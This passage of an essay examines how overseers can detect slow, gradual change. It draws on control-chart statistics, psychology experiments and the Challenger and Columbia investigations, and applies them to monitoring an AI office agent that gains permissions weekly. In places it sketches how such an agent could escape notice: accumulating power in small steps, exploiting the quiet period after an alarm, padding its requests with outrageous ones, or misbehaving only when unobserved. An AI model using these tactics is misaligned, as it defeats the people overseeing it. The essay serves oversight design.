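One good reason to update a baseline is that the original may be inaccurate. Huberts, Goedhart and Does simulated charts that started with a baseline of only 50 readings and updated it when the recent data looked normal enough. In one setting, with a shift of half a standard deviation, more than 60% of the Shewhart charts included shifted readings in the baseline before they raised an alarm. Yet updating sometimes led to faster detection, presumably because 50 readings had given a poor baseline. Huberts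 and colleagues recommend updating only when there is enough evidence that the process is normal.

The harm from updating a chart's limits also depends on what people do after an alarm. *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance* (Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does, 2019) simulated charts that updated their limits after every sample. Some simulated operators could tell whether an alarm was real and, if it was, remove the bad data back to the start of the shift. Others had to rely on the chart. For a small shift and a baseline of 200 samples, Shewhart charts flagged 2.8% of the shifted samples when operators could check alarms and 1.7% when they couldn't. CUSUM charts, which accumulate evidence across samples, flagged 13% and 12%, so they detected far more and lost proportionally less when the baseline was contaminated.

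The other reason is that what counts as normal may really change. In *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026) give the example of a computer processor's temperature, which rises and falls with its workload. They propose a chart whose limits follow a weighted average of recent readings. This makes sense for processors, but limits that follow an agent's holdings would also rise with a slow, steady gain.

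Another approach is to keep the baseline fixed and report a change only when the deviation is large enough to matter. Bastian and Dette (2025) develop a test of this kind in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*. Their main example is global temperature, with the pre-industrial average as the baseline and 1.5 degrees Celsius as the threshold. The test compares the baseline with averages over many stretches of the record. Short stretches can reveal a large, brief excess over the threshold, and long stretches can reveal a small, persistent one. The test examines a whole record after the fact, so it is closer to an audit than to continuous monitoring.

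For the office agent, the baseline could be the power it held in its first month, and the threshold could be a level the company had decided in advance not to accept. That would avoid an alarm in week 11 that keeps going off for a trustworthy agent. Somebody would still have to choose the threshold, and Bastian and Dette say the choice needs careful discussion in each application.

### What a longer record cannot fix

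The average of 100 readings has a tenth of the independent noise of a single reading, and the average of 10,000 has a hundredth. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the readings share, just as extra steps don't help a monitor that can't detect them. For example, if a list of an agent's permissions leaves out those it holds indirectly, through its control of other software, every check of the list has the same gap.

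A constant error cancels out if it is also in the baseline, but an error that changes over time can hide a drift or look like one. Nesen and colleagues worry about this because the company that supplies their AI judge could change the model without telling them. Judges can be quite sensitive to a mismatch between model and prompt. When they gave GPT-5 a scoring prompt that they had tuned for another model, its ability to separate bad recommendations from acceptable ones fell from 0.836 to 0.528, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Their remedy is to have the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of examples. If the scores change, the judge has probably changed.

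Legitimate growth is harder to deal with. Suppose an agent's weekly payments rise by 0.1 units per week because the company is growing. At another company, payments rise at the same rate, but growth accounts for 0.09 of the increase and improper payments for 0.01. After 1,000 weeks, with the same noise as before, an overseer could estimate the slope to within about 0.0002. That is easily precise enough to tell 0.10 from 0.09, but the slope is 0.10 at both companies. With more data, the overseer could estimate the total slope more precisely but still couldn't tell how much of it is improper.

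To separate the two, the overseer needs other information about how much growth to expect. The overseer could compare payments with the number of deliveries, or compare the office with similar offices that don't use the agent. Such comparisons let statisticians apply cumulative tests, after the fact, to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor and murderer. The overseer could also pick a few payments at random each month and check that the goods arrived.

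But the comparison must be with something the agent doesn't control. The number of suppliers would be a poor choice once the agent can add suppliers itself. Disk usage can't show whether the agent needs to delete logs if the agent filled the disk.

### False alarms

Raising the threshold b makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. For a single monitor, this is a fairly good tradeoff. Adding 2.3 to b makes the guaranteed average time between false alarms ten times as long. It increases the detection delay by about a third if the monitor tracks the rate and by about 10% if it tracks the level.

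However, a large company may have many agents and take many measurements of each. If it tracks 1,000 numbers every day, and each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days, staff will face one false alarm a day on average. Raising the threshold to ln 1,000,000 would reduce that to at most about one every 1,000 days, but it would double the delay for the rate monitors and increase it by about 26% for the level monitors. Real data also have busy seasons and bursts of activity, which cause more false alarms than independent noise would.

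In practice, the number of alarms people can handle may determine the threshold. At Target, Nesen and colleagues deployed a scoring prompt that caught 58% of the bad recommendations in a benchmark, although their original prompt had caught 75%. One of their several practical reasons was that the new prompt flagged fewer recommendations (about 20% instead of 24%), a number the reviewers could keep up with.

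Louw and colleagues warn that operators who get repeated false alarms may start to disregard real ones. Their chart therefore ignores further signals for a set number of readings after each alarm. This prevents repeated alarms about the same change, but they acknowledge that a long pause can delay detection of the next change. An AI agent that had just set off an alarm could use the pause to gain more autonomy.

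An administrator who resets a fixed baseline after every alarm also turns it into a moving one, updated by hand.

### What an incident-free record shows

A company might reasonably expand an agent's autonomy because nothing has gone wrong so far. The strength of that evidence depends on how many tasks the agent has done under comparable conditions. If each task independently has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of no incidents in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 tasks, this is 5% when p is about 0.3%. More generally, after n tasks with no incidents, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three".

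The rule assumes that the rate stays the same. If the agent did 750 of the 1,000 tasks before it got its latest permissions, it did only 250 at its current level of autonomy, and the bound is about 1.2%. The earlier tasks are still useful evidence about work that the new permissions don't affect, but they can't show how the agent uses those permissions.

Suppose the office agent does 20 tasks a week and gains one permission a week. It then never does more than 20 tasks at any one level of autonomy, and 20 tasks without an incident only put the rate below about 14%. If the company instead granted 13 permissions at the start of each quarter, the agent would do 260 tasks before the next change, which is enough for a bound of about 1.2%. Either way, the agent has 104 permissions by the end of the second year. For this kind of evidence, the long pauses help and the small size of the steps doesn't.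 (A batch of 13 would also set off the alarm for more than five permissions in a week.)

The rule also assumes that someone notices every incident. If people notice only half of them, the bound after 1,000 clean tasks is 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If the agent misbehaves only when nobody can tell, the rule gives no bound. Even a true rate of 0.3% could mean three incidents in every 1,000 tasks, which an agent working around the clock might complete in a week.

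## Studies of how people judge gradual change

A person who approves an AI agent's requests also has an alert threshold and a baseline, but these are unwritten and can shift without the person noticing. Psychologists have compared how people respond to gradual and sudden changes of the same size, both when watching someone else and when facing a temptation themselves. The results conflict, and the study closest to the office manager's situation is no longer credible.

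### Watching someone else's standards slip

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, reported four experiments on people whose job was to catch cheating. In the first, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and accepted or rejected someone else's estimate of the money in it. To accept, they had to sign a statement that they believed the estimate was within 10% of the truth. The jar always held about $10. Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14, while the other half saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. In the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the gradual group accepted 52% and the abrupt group 24%.

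In the second experiment, 74 people went through a similar series, then made their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23. If these results were sound, they would suggest that a slow change can shift a reviewer's own sense of the truth as well as her willingness to object.

But Max Bazerman no longer stands by *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*. In a February 2025 message on the paper's Many Co-Authors page, he writes that he took part in a direct replication of one representative study and that it did not confirm the original results. According to that page, Francesca Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had the raw data. Many Co-Authors posts researchers' reports about their own papers without vetting them. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* is the first in a series of posts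 about evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino co-authored. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and she denies committing fraud.

The 2009 paper also contains a statistical error. One test in the second experiment is based on 200 judgments, but 74 people judging two estimates each make only 148. The difference between the groups would still be large after a correction, but a replication failed and there is no data to check, so the paper can't be used as evidence about the effect of pace.

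There is better evidence from vision research that people can miss a gradual change while looking straight at it. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change Blindness in the Absence of a Visual Disruption*, showed people photographs in which something slowly faded or changed color. People often missed changes that would have been obvious if they had happened instantly. In one experiment, they noticed more changes when a blank screen briefly separated the old picture from the new one than when the picture changed gradually. The participants looked at each picture for only seconds, so the result is limited evidence about how people judge a request for access. It does fit the idea that comparing two snapshots, roughly as an auditor does with two lists of permissions, can work better than watching continuously.

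### Getting used to one's own misconduct

More studies have looked at people who are tempted to cheat than at people who watch for cheating. *The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four multi-round studies. People whose temptations grew gradually were more likely to behave unethically than people who suddenly faced a large one, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The slippery slope is all downhill*. Welsh and colleagues attribute this to moral disengagement, in which someone who has found an excuse for a small offense can use it again for a slightly larger one. The effect seems fairly easy to disrupt. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which thinking about risks and bad outcomes just before a chance to cheat was enough to prevent cheating.

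In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) measured how lies grow by asking 55 people to advise a partner, over 60 rounds, on how much money was in a jar of pennies. The partner was secretly working with the researchers. When exaggerating benefited the participants, they did it more and more. In a second experiment, 25 people also told lies that benefited only the partner, but those lies didn't grow significantly, so practice alone doesn't explain the growth.

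Garrett and colleagues also scanned the brains of 25 participants. They looked at a region made up mostly of the amygdala, which responds to emotional events. The region's response to a lie of a given size weakened over the rounds, and a larger drop predicted a larger increase in the next lie. None of the participants who described their strategy said they had meant to exaggerate gradually.

People who escalate like this might eventually trigger an alert, because their offenses grow until one crosses the threshold. That would support the view that slow accumulation is easier to catch. But the office agent's steps don't grow, since it never gains more than one permission a week.

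*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite of a slippery slope in four experiments. In the first, 86 students each played the head of a construction company competing for contracts (described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a ‘Golden Opportunity’ to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*). Some could invite the official in charge on a private vacation, which would give them an advantage in every later round. Others could first invite the official to a banquet, for a smaller advantage, and add the vacation afterwards. Both routes cost the same in total.

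Far more people bribed the official with a vacation, the severe bribe, when they could offer it right away than when they had to reach it gradually. In *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, Jacobs reports that the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher when people could offer it at once. If 60% of people did so at once, about 24% would do so by the gradual route. According to *Leaping into Corruption* in Scientific American, the pattern held online, in person and with real money.

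Welsh and Köbis may have gotten opposite results because the first step feels different. A banquet for an official is already a bribe, so someone who takes the gradual route has to decide to be corrupt twice. Köbis suggests that people may be reluctant to do this repeatedly, especially in quick succession, and may prefer to get the whole benefit from a single act. Gradual steps may lead people into misconduct more easily when the first ones don't feel like offenses. If so, the office permissions are closer to the Welsh experiments, since a request to send meeting invitations is innocent. Newer work also treats the slippery-slope effect as conditional. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (2025) examines the role of satisfaction with pay in making the effect disappear. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) discusses it alongside a "cheat-at-the-end" effect, in which people are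 more likely to cheat when they are about to run out of opportunities.

All these experiments are about human wrongdoers, and there is little reason to expect an AI agent to feel guilt or get used to it as they do. The findings are more relevant to the staff around the agent. When the office manager signs an approval without reading the request, she commits a small offense, and the next unread approval may be easier.

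### Standards can also tighten

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports that people may widen their idea of a problem as the problem becomes rarer. Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and had to say whether each dot was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. By the end, they called dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the change or paid them to stay consistent.

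In another experiment, closer to oversight, participants acted as an ethics committee and decided which scientific studies should go ahead. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject proposals that they would have accepted earlier.

When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people's idea of blue narrowed, and they called fewer borderline dots blue. Slow accumulation resembles this case. If each request is slightly more intrusive than the last, the reviewer sees more and more intrusive requests, and a borderline one looks mild by comparison. An agent could even make its real requests look mild by mixing in some outrageous ones that it expected the reviewer to refuse. So the study is often good evidence that slow accumulation is harder to catch, although it is usually cited for the opposite tendency, in which people's idea of blue widened as blue dots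 became rarer. That tendency seems to be good for overseers, because if an agent behaves well for a year, its reviewers might start to object to smaller things. But it would also make incident counts misleading, since the number of reports could stay level while the incidents became milder.

The effect also depends on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task with and without feedback in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*. Without feedback, people widened their idea of blue as blue dots became rare, as before. When people learned after each answer whether they had been right, they instead became more reluctant to call an ambiguous dot blue. That matches many studies of visual search, including simulated baggage screening, in which people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

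The office manager soon hears about a payment to the wrong supplier, because the right supplier complains, but she may never learn that a permission she approved was unnecessary. It is hard to predict which way her standard would move. She might become stricter about payments and more lenient about permissions.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't. Near misses could warn people of a danger without the harm of an accident, but people may treat them as successes. This near-miss bias is one way normalization of deviance can start.

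In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including students and NASA staff and contractors, to evaluate the manager of a fictional unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, skipping a review and leaving a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version the mission went well. In another the flaw caused a problem, but the mission survived because the spacecraft happened to be facing the right way. In the third the flaw ruined the mission. Participants rated the manager whose mission survived by luck about as highly as the one whose mission had no problem, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

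Another task put participants in charge of a Mars rover with a severe dust storm in the forecast. They could stop and wait, or drive on and risk losing the rover. Participants who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. Everyone had been given the same probability of damage. The earlier escapes didn't change it, but they made the drive feel safer. When no probability is given, surviving several storms is usually some evidence that storms aren't so dangerous.

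The bias depends heavily on how people describe the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people became more complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but that this effect weakened or reversed when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Suppose the office agent pays an invoice twice, and an honest supplier sends the money back. The log entry could read "duplicate payment, resolved" or "lost $480, recovered because the supplier told us". Both are accurate, but the second is more likely to make someone reconsider the permission from week 41.

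Near misses therefore support both sides of the argument about pace. Slow expansion gives overseers more near misses to learn from, but if overseers count these near misses as successes, they will see them as reasons to expand the agent's autonomy further.

### How quickly people forget what was normal

Researchers can use temperature records to study people's baselines outside the laboratory, because the true level is known. In *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analyzed over two billion social media posts from the United States to measure how much people wrote about the weather when the temperature in their county was unusual for the time of year. People commented a lot at first, but much less once similar temperatures had recurred for a few years. The baseline that best explained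 the posts was the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

This is a moving baseline, like the twelve-week average for the office agent, and it has the same weakness. Moore and colleagues combined their estimate with climate projections in which temperatures rise a great deal over the century, but the gap between each year's temperature and the recent past stays close to zero.

However, unusual temperatures also made the general tone of people's posts more negative, and that effect did not fade as the comments about weather did. It seems that people still suffered from the heat or cold but stopped remarking on it. This should worry a company that relies on staff to report problems with an agent, because a drop in complaints could mean either that the agent had improved or that everyone had come to expect the problem.

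Posts are an imperfect measure, because people may know that a summer is hotter than those of their childhood and find it too dull to mention. Also, if a memory of two to eight years applied to software, people could notice much of a two-year accumulation. It may not apply, because everyone experiences the weather every day, whereas the office manager thinks about the agent's permissions mainly when it asks for another one.

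Staff turnover can shorten an organization's memory further. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in 1995 that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, a problem he called the shifting baseline syndrome. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) tested the idea in *Rapidly Shifting Environmental Baselines among Fishers of the Gulf of California* by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations. The fishers had expert knowledge and a strong financial interest in noticing the decline, yet the oldest named about five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest.

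That weakens one argument for expanding an agent's permissions slowly, which is that new staff will question permissions their colleagues have grown used to. A new manager may assume that the calendar assistant has always been able to pay suppliers, unless someone shows her a list of the permissions it had on its first day.

### Showing a slow trend as yes or no

In *Binary Climate Data Visuals Amplify Perceived Impact of Climate Change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested a way to make gradual change more noticeable. Some participants saw a chart of a town's winter temperatures, which rose slowly and irregularly over several decades. Others saw a chart of whether the local lake had frozen each winter. Both charts reflected the same warming. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the yes-or-no data judged the impact of climate change to be 0.4 standard deviations greater,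 a moderate effect equivalent to a shift from the 50th percentile to about the 66th.

Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested an explanation. A run of frozen winters followed by a run of unfrozen ones gives people the impression of a sudden shift, even when the underlying trend is gradual. This is statistically odd, because the lake record contains less information than the temperatures, and a CUSUM or any similar test would generally do better with the temperatures. But people don't run such tests in their heads, so the lake record may still be better for them.

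The office could record its agent's powers in the same way, by asking a few fixed questions every month:

| Question | First week with the answer "yes" |
|---|---|
| Can the agent spend money without a signature? | 41 |
| Can it both create a supplier and pay it? | 41 |
| Can it also delete records of what it did? | 76 |
| Can it give other software access? | 97 |

The table reduces two years of 104 similar-looking approvals to a handful of changes from "no" to "yes", each an obvious occasion for somebody to object. The questions also stay fixed while the manager's sense of what is normal shifts. But someone must choose the right questions in advance, and the table would show no further changes if an agent kept gaining power after week 97.

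Liu and colleagues measured how large a change seemed to people, not how accurately they judged it. A yes-or-no chart could also make a harmless trend look alarming. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the effect would last until the twentieth monthly report, when readers may have become used to seeing "yes".

### From minutes in a laboratory to years at work

Most of these experiments took less than an hour. Participants made dozens or hundreds of quick decisions with little at stake, and usually had no way to look back at earlier cases. A professional reviewer has records, colleagues and a career to protect, but also has much longer to forget how things used to be. It is therefore unclear whether people judge gradual change better or worse at work than in these experiments.

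*Decision Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) covers asylum judges and baseball umpires in the United States and loan officers in India. All three groups were somewhat more likely to say no right after saying yes, regardless of the merits of the case, and the tendency was stronger after a run of similar decisions. On its own, this would make a reviewer stricter after a long series of approvals, which is the opposite of approval fatigue. But the tendency was weaker among experienced people, when incentives for accuracy were stronger, and when cases were further apart in time. So at least one bias seen in rapid decisions shrinks under more realistic conditions, and it might barely affect someone who handles one request a week. Forgetting the original standard, by contrast, could well get worse with longer gaps.

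None of the experiments described here involved an AI system, but it would be fairly easy to run one that did. Researchers could write 104 access requests like those in the office, including ten that a sensible reviewer should refuse. One group of professionals would see them in order of increasing reach, spread over several months, and a second group would see the same requests in random order. If the first group approved more of the ten, that would be direct evidence that the gradual order weakens human review. A third group could see the requests in the gradual order with the agent's full list of permissions beside each one, to test whether seeing the total would fix the problem.

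## Shuttle and airliner accidents: how organizations came to accept warning signs

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed. NASA had known for more than four years that hot gas sometimes burned these seals, but it kept flying the shuttle. Vaughan based the idea of normalization of deviance on this case. It is better evidence about slow change at work than a short laboratory task, because the people involved were experts with a great deal at stake who had to write down why they thought each flight was safe.

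### Burned seals from the second flight onward

Workers joined the segments of each booster at the launch site. Each of these "field joints" had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, and a layer of putty to keep hot gas away from both. According to the Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected the gas to reach the O-rings at all, so the original baseline was zero damage.

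Doubts about the joint began in 1977, when a test showed that it opened slightly under pressure. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. Thiokol didn't expect this to cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos over the next 15 months, and the Commission found no reply to the second. NASA kept the design. These were the main decisions that followed:

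| Date | What happened | What NASA or Thiokol decided |
|---|---|---|
| Nov. 1980 | Review before the first flight | Rating "1R": a failure could destroy the shuttle, but there is a backup |
| Nov. 1981 | Second flight: gas burns 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring | No mention at the top-level review for the next flight |
| Dec. 1982 | Tests show that the backup may not seal once the joint opens | Rating "1" (no backup). In March 1983 NASA waives its rule requiring one |
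| Feb. 1984 | Tenth flight: erosion in two joints | "Acceptable", because calculations put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
| Jan. 1985 | Coldest launch so far: gas gets past the primary O-rings in two field joints and heats a backup | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | In a joint at the nozzle, the primary O-ring never seals, and the gas erodes the backup too | A formal "launch constraint" in July, which the booster manager waives for each later flight |
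| Jan. 1986 | Forecast well below freezing | Launch |

The damage became more common and changed in kind, but its depth peaked early. The 0.053-inch burn from the second flight was the deepest ever found on a primary O-ring in a field joint of a recovered booster, so an alarm set to go off at a new record depth would not have gone off in the next four years. That burn may even have made later ones look ordinary, because engineers compared new damage with what they had already seen. NASA found damage in field joints on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next fifteen. At first a primary O-ring was scorched, and later gas got past one.

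The safety margin NASA used to approve flights was much smaller than the one it later described to the Commission. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, testified that the O-rings could tolerate about two and a half times the erosion NASA had seen in field joints. He was comparing the 0.053-inch burn with a later test in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inches missing. But NASA had approved flights by comparing a supposed maximum erosion of 0.090 inches with an earlier test in which a ring sealed with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. Then an O-ring in the nozzle joint on an April 1985 flight turned out to have lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum.

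Analysts explained that the maximum applied only if the O-ring sealed at first, and that this one had never sealed because a leak check had missed a fault. They may well have been right, but Sally Ride, a physicist and astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the failed prediction for one joint gave reason to doubt the similar prediction for the other.

Meanwhile the official rating became stricter, from 1R to 1. (The *Columbia* accident board later gave these ratings in the opposite order, but the dated documents quoted by the Rogers Commission support the order given here.) The stricter rating made little practical difference. Managers who approved the waiver told the Commission that they had still expected the backup to work in most cases, and some paperwork went on calling the joint 1R long afterwards.

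One safety measure probably made the damage worse. Technicians checked that an O-ring sealed by forcing air into the space between the two rings. NASA raised the test pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch because the putty could hide a leak at lower pressures. The stronger test also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the O-ring. Nozzle joints were damaged on 12% of flights at the lowest test pressure and 88% at the highest. NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection and found it reassuring, because it let them explain the growing number of burns as a side effect of the test rather than a sign of a bad seal.

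The tracking system didn't help much either. Mulloy waived the launch constraint six times in a row, and the senior managers responsible for the launch did not know the constraint existed. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the request to close this one, although he was on a team still trying to fix it. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff at Marshall marked the problem closed five days before the launch, which Mulloy later called an error.

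### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers recommended by telephone that NASA not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the O-ring temperature on the January 1985 flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had inspected the joints from that flight and found jet-black soot behind the primary O-rings. Someone on the call objected that a flight at 75°F had also left soot behind an O-ring. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left far more, but he couldn't quantify the effect of cold when NASA asked him to.

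George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk among themselves. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol withdrew its objection. Lund told the Rogers Commission that the company normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that evening it had somehow ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, decided not to pass the matter up.

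The engineers' limit of 53°F also shows how far the standard had moved. They chose it because it was the temperature of the coldest flight in their experience, even though gas had got past two O-rings on that flight. By then, even the people arguing for caution were using damage that NASA had already accepted as their baseline for risk.

### Why each decision seemed reasonable

Vaughan argues that the people who made these decisions followed the rules and sincerely thought the shuttle was safe to fly. They worked on an experimental vehicle that came back with anomalies on every mission, so another anomaly wasn't alarming in itself. She describes the evidence they received as:

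- **Mixed.** A flight with damage would often be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem or understood it. For example, field joints burned in August 1984, and the flights in October and November came back clean. The next flight was the one in January 1985.
- **Weak.** Some incidents were worse than usual but had causes that seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol blamed the January 1985 damage partly on the worst temperature change in Florida's history.
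- **Routine.** Eventually damage became so frequent that it looked like a sign that the joint was working as predicted.

These patterns can arise when bad flights are spread out over time. If several had come back in the same week, there would have been no clean flights in between to reassure people.

Production pressure made it harder for NASA to stop for an ambiguous problem. The agency depended on Congress for its annual budget and had promised frequent flights. It halted flights for obviously dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it would not stop for months to study a seal that seemed to be tolerating some damage.

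Before each launch, NASA put the risk assessment through four levels of review, with open and adversarial discussion. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy explains why this didn't help. People at the higher levels relied on the engineers at the bottom for their analysis, so each level mostly ratified the judgment of the level below. In February 1985, for instance, an 18-page briefing at Marshall warned that low temperatures made leaks past the O-rings more likely. The version that reached the top-level review was a single page and didn't mention temperature. An outside safety panel was more independent, but it visited infrequently and depended on NASA's engineers to tell it which problems were serious.

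The Rogers Commission puts more weight on poor communication. It says the launch would have been highly unlikely if the final decision-makers had known all the facts. That is plausible for the night before the launch, because they hadn't heard about the engineers' objections, but it is less convincing for the previous years. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol presented NASA headquarters with a detailed history of the burned O-rings, which the Commission itself thought was enough to require a fix before the next flight. The presenters concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and headquarters allowed it. Vaughan's explanation fits this better, because headquarters managers received the history and the reassuring interpretation together.

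Vaughan writes that a long incubation period before an accident nevertheless "provides greater opportunity to intervene and to turn things around". At NASA, that period included nine more flights after the near-failure of January 1985, with an engineering review before each one.

### *Columbia* and the label "in-family"

NASA reassigned managers, rewrote procedures and reorganized its safety offices after *Challenger*. It then flew 87 missions without a major accident. On the next mission, in early 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off *Columbia*'s fuel tank and struck the shuttle's wing 82 seconds after launch. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts.

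The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history much like that of the O-rings. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam falling from the fuel tank to be a problem, but it may have fallen on every mission. Large pieces had come off one part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which NASA had usable images. Because the shuttle survived, and NASA had always expected to replace some of its heat-resistant tiles between flights, NASA came to see foam damage as a maintenance issue.

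After *Challenger*, NASA began to sort anomalies into "in-family", meaning within the engineers' experience, and "out-of-family". NASA sensibly wanted to direct attention to new and serious problems, but the sorting also led people to pay less attention to violations of the design rules because they were familiar. The Board compares the engineers' experience base to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger and larger anomalies.

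This baseline is set by the worst event that people have accepted, so it can rise but never fall, however many good months follow. The twelve-week average for the office agent, by contrast, would fall again if the agent gave up some permissions. Suppose reviewers investigate an anomaly only if it is more than 20% worse than the worst one so far. Ten increases of 20% in a row would all pass without investigation, and the final anomaly would be about six times as bad as the original.

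NASA's engineers also examined foam strikes one at a time. In October 2002, a large piece of foam dented a ring on one of the boosters. It was the first known loss from that part of the tank in ten years and the biggest hit so far. Managers gave it a lower status than earlier strikes and set a deadline for a fix, then postponed the deadline until after *Columbia*'s flight. The Board says each decision seemed correct on its own. It was also surprised by how long NASA took to assemble data on the trend when investigators asked for it. Vaughan writes that NASA set up data systems to track trends after *Challenger*, but in 2003 the Board found no systematic procedure for spotting them, so this safeguard had apparently eroded too.

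Thiokol's engineers had left a trail of increasingly worried memos about O-rings, but the Board found no similar trail about foam, so better protection for dissenters might not have helped before Columbia's launch. After the launch, engineers who had seen the strike on film asked for better images of the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images without explaining how, so the engineers, as in 1986, had to prove there was a danger before they could get the evidence for it.

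NASA treated some other warnings as emergencies. Despite similar pressure to fly, it stopped flights, sometimes for months, when it found faulty wiring and cracked metal balls in another part of the shuttle. Engineers could easily see how these faults might destroy a shuttle, which set them apart from the foam. The danger of giving an AI agent its sixtieth permission would probably be harder to see, as it was with the foam.

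### What the flight record contained

Before *Challenger*'s final launch, NASA already had evidence in its files that cold damaged the seals. The Rogers Commission counts O-ring damage on 4 of the 21 earlier launches at air temperatures of 61°F or above, and on all three colder launches. These counts cover damage in field joints, the type of joint that failed on *Challenger*.

On the night before the launch, people compared only the flights with damage. The temperatures of the joints on those seven flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 degrees. Four were fairly cold and three were fairly warm, which doesn't look like much of a pattern. But the undamaged flights are needed to show how often cold and warm flights had come back with damage. With them included, the Commission's data look like this:

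| Temperature of the joint | Flights with damaged field joints | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The table omits one flight whose boosters sank. If the seven damaged flights had been chosen at random from the 23, the chance of including all four of the coldest would be about 0.4%.

Incident logs for AI agents can have the same flaw. A log might show that an agent misbehaved four times at night and three times during the day. If the agent did only four tasks at night and 19 during the day, it misbehaved far more often per task at night, but readers couldn't tell this from a log that contains only incidents.

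The pattern of cold-weather damage was visible quite early. After the January 1985 flight, NASA had records for 14 flights with recovered boosters. All three cold flights had damaged field joints, compared with 2 of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. That wasn't conclusive, but it was a good reason to find out how O-rings behave in the cold.

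This result depends, however, on which joints are counted. If damage to nozzle joints is included, the number of warm flights with damage rises from 3 to 10 out of 19, and the probability of a pattern this strong arising by chance rises from 0.4% to about 11%. Someone who pooled all the joints could reasonably have missed the effect. But Thiokol had given a good reason to keep them separate in August 1985, when it said that the backup O-ring was less likely to work in a field joint than in a nozzle joint.

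The higher pressure NASA used in later leak checks may have contributed to the damage, but it can't easily explain the difference between cold and warm days. All four cold flights took place after NASA raised the pressure. But among the 15 flights whose field joints were tested at the highest pressure, damage appeared on all four cold ones and only 2 of the 11 warm ones.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used only data from before the accident to estimate how likely a disaster had been. They fitted a curve relating the chance of damage to temperature, and estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, the launch temperature. Delaying the launch until it was 60°F would have reduced that to about 2%.

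Even a 2% risk per flight is very high for a vehicle with people on board, but it was hard to detect from the flight record. At that risk, the chance of 24 successes in a row is about 62%. By the rule of three, 24 successes show only that the risk is probably below about 12%.

### How cold could the seals get?

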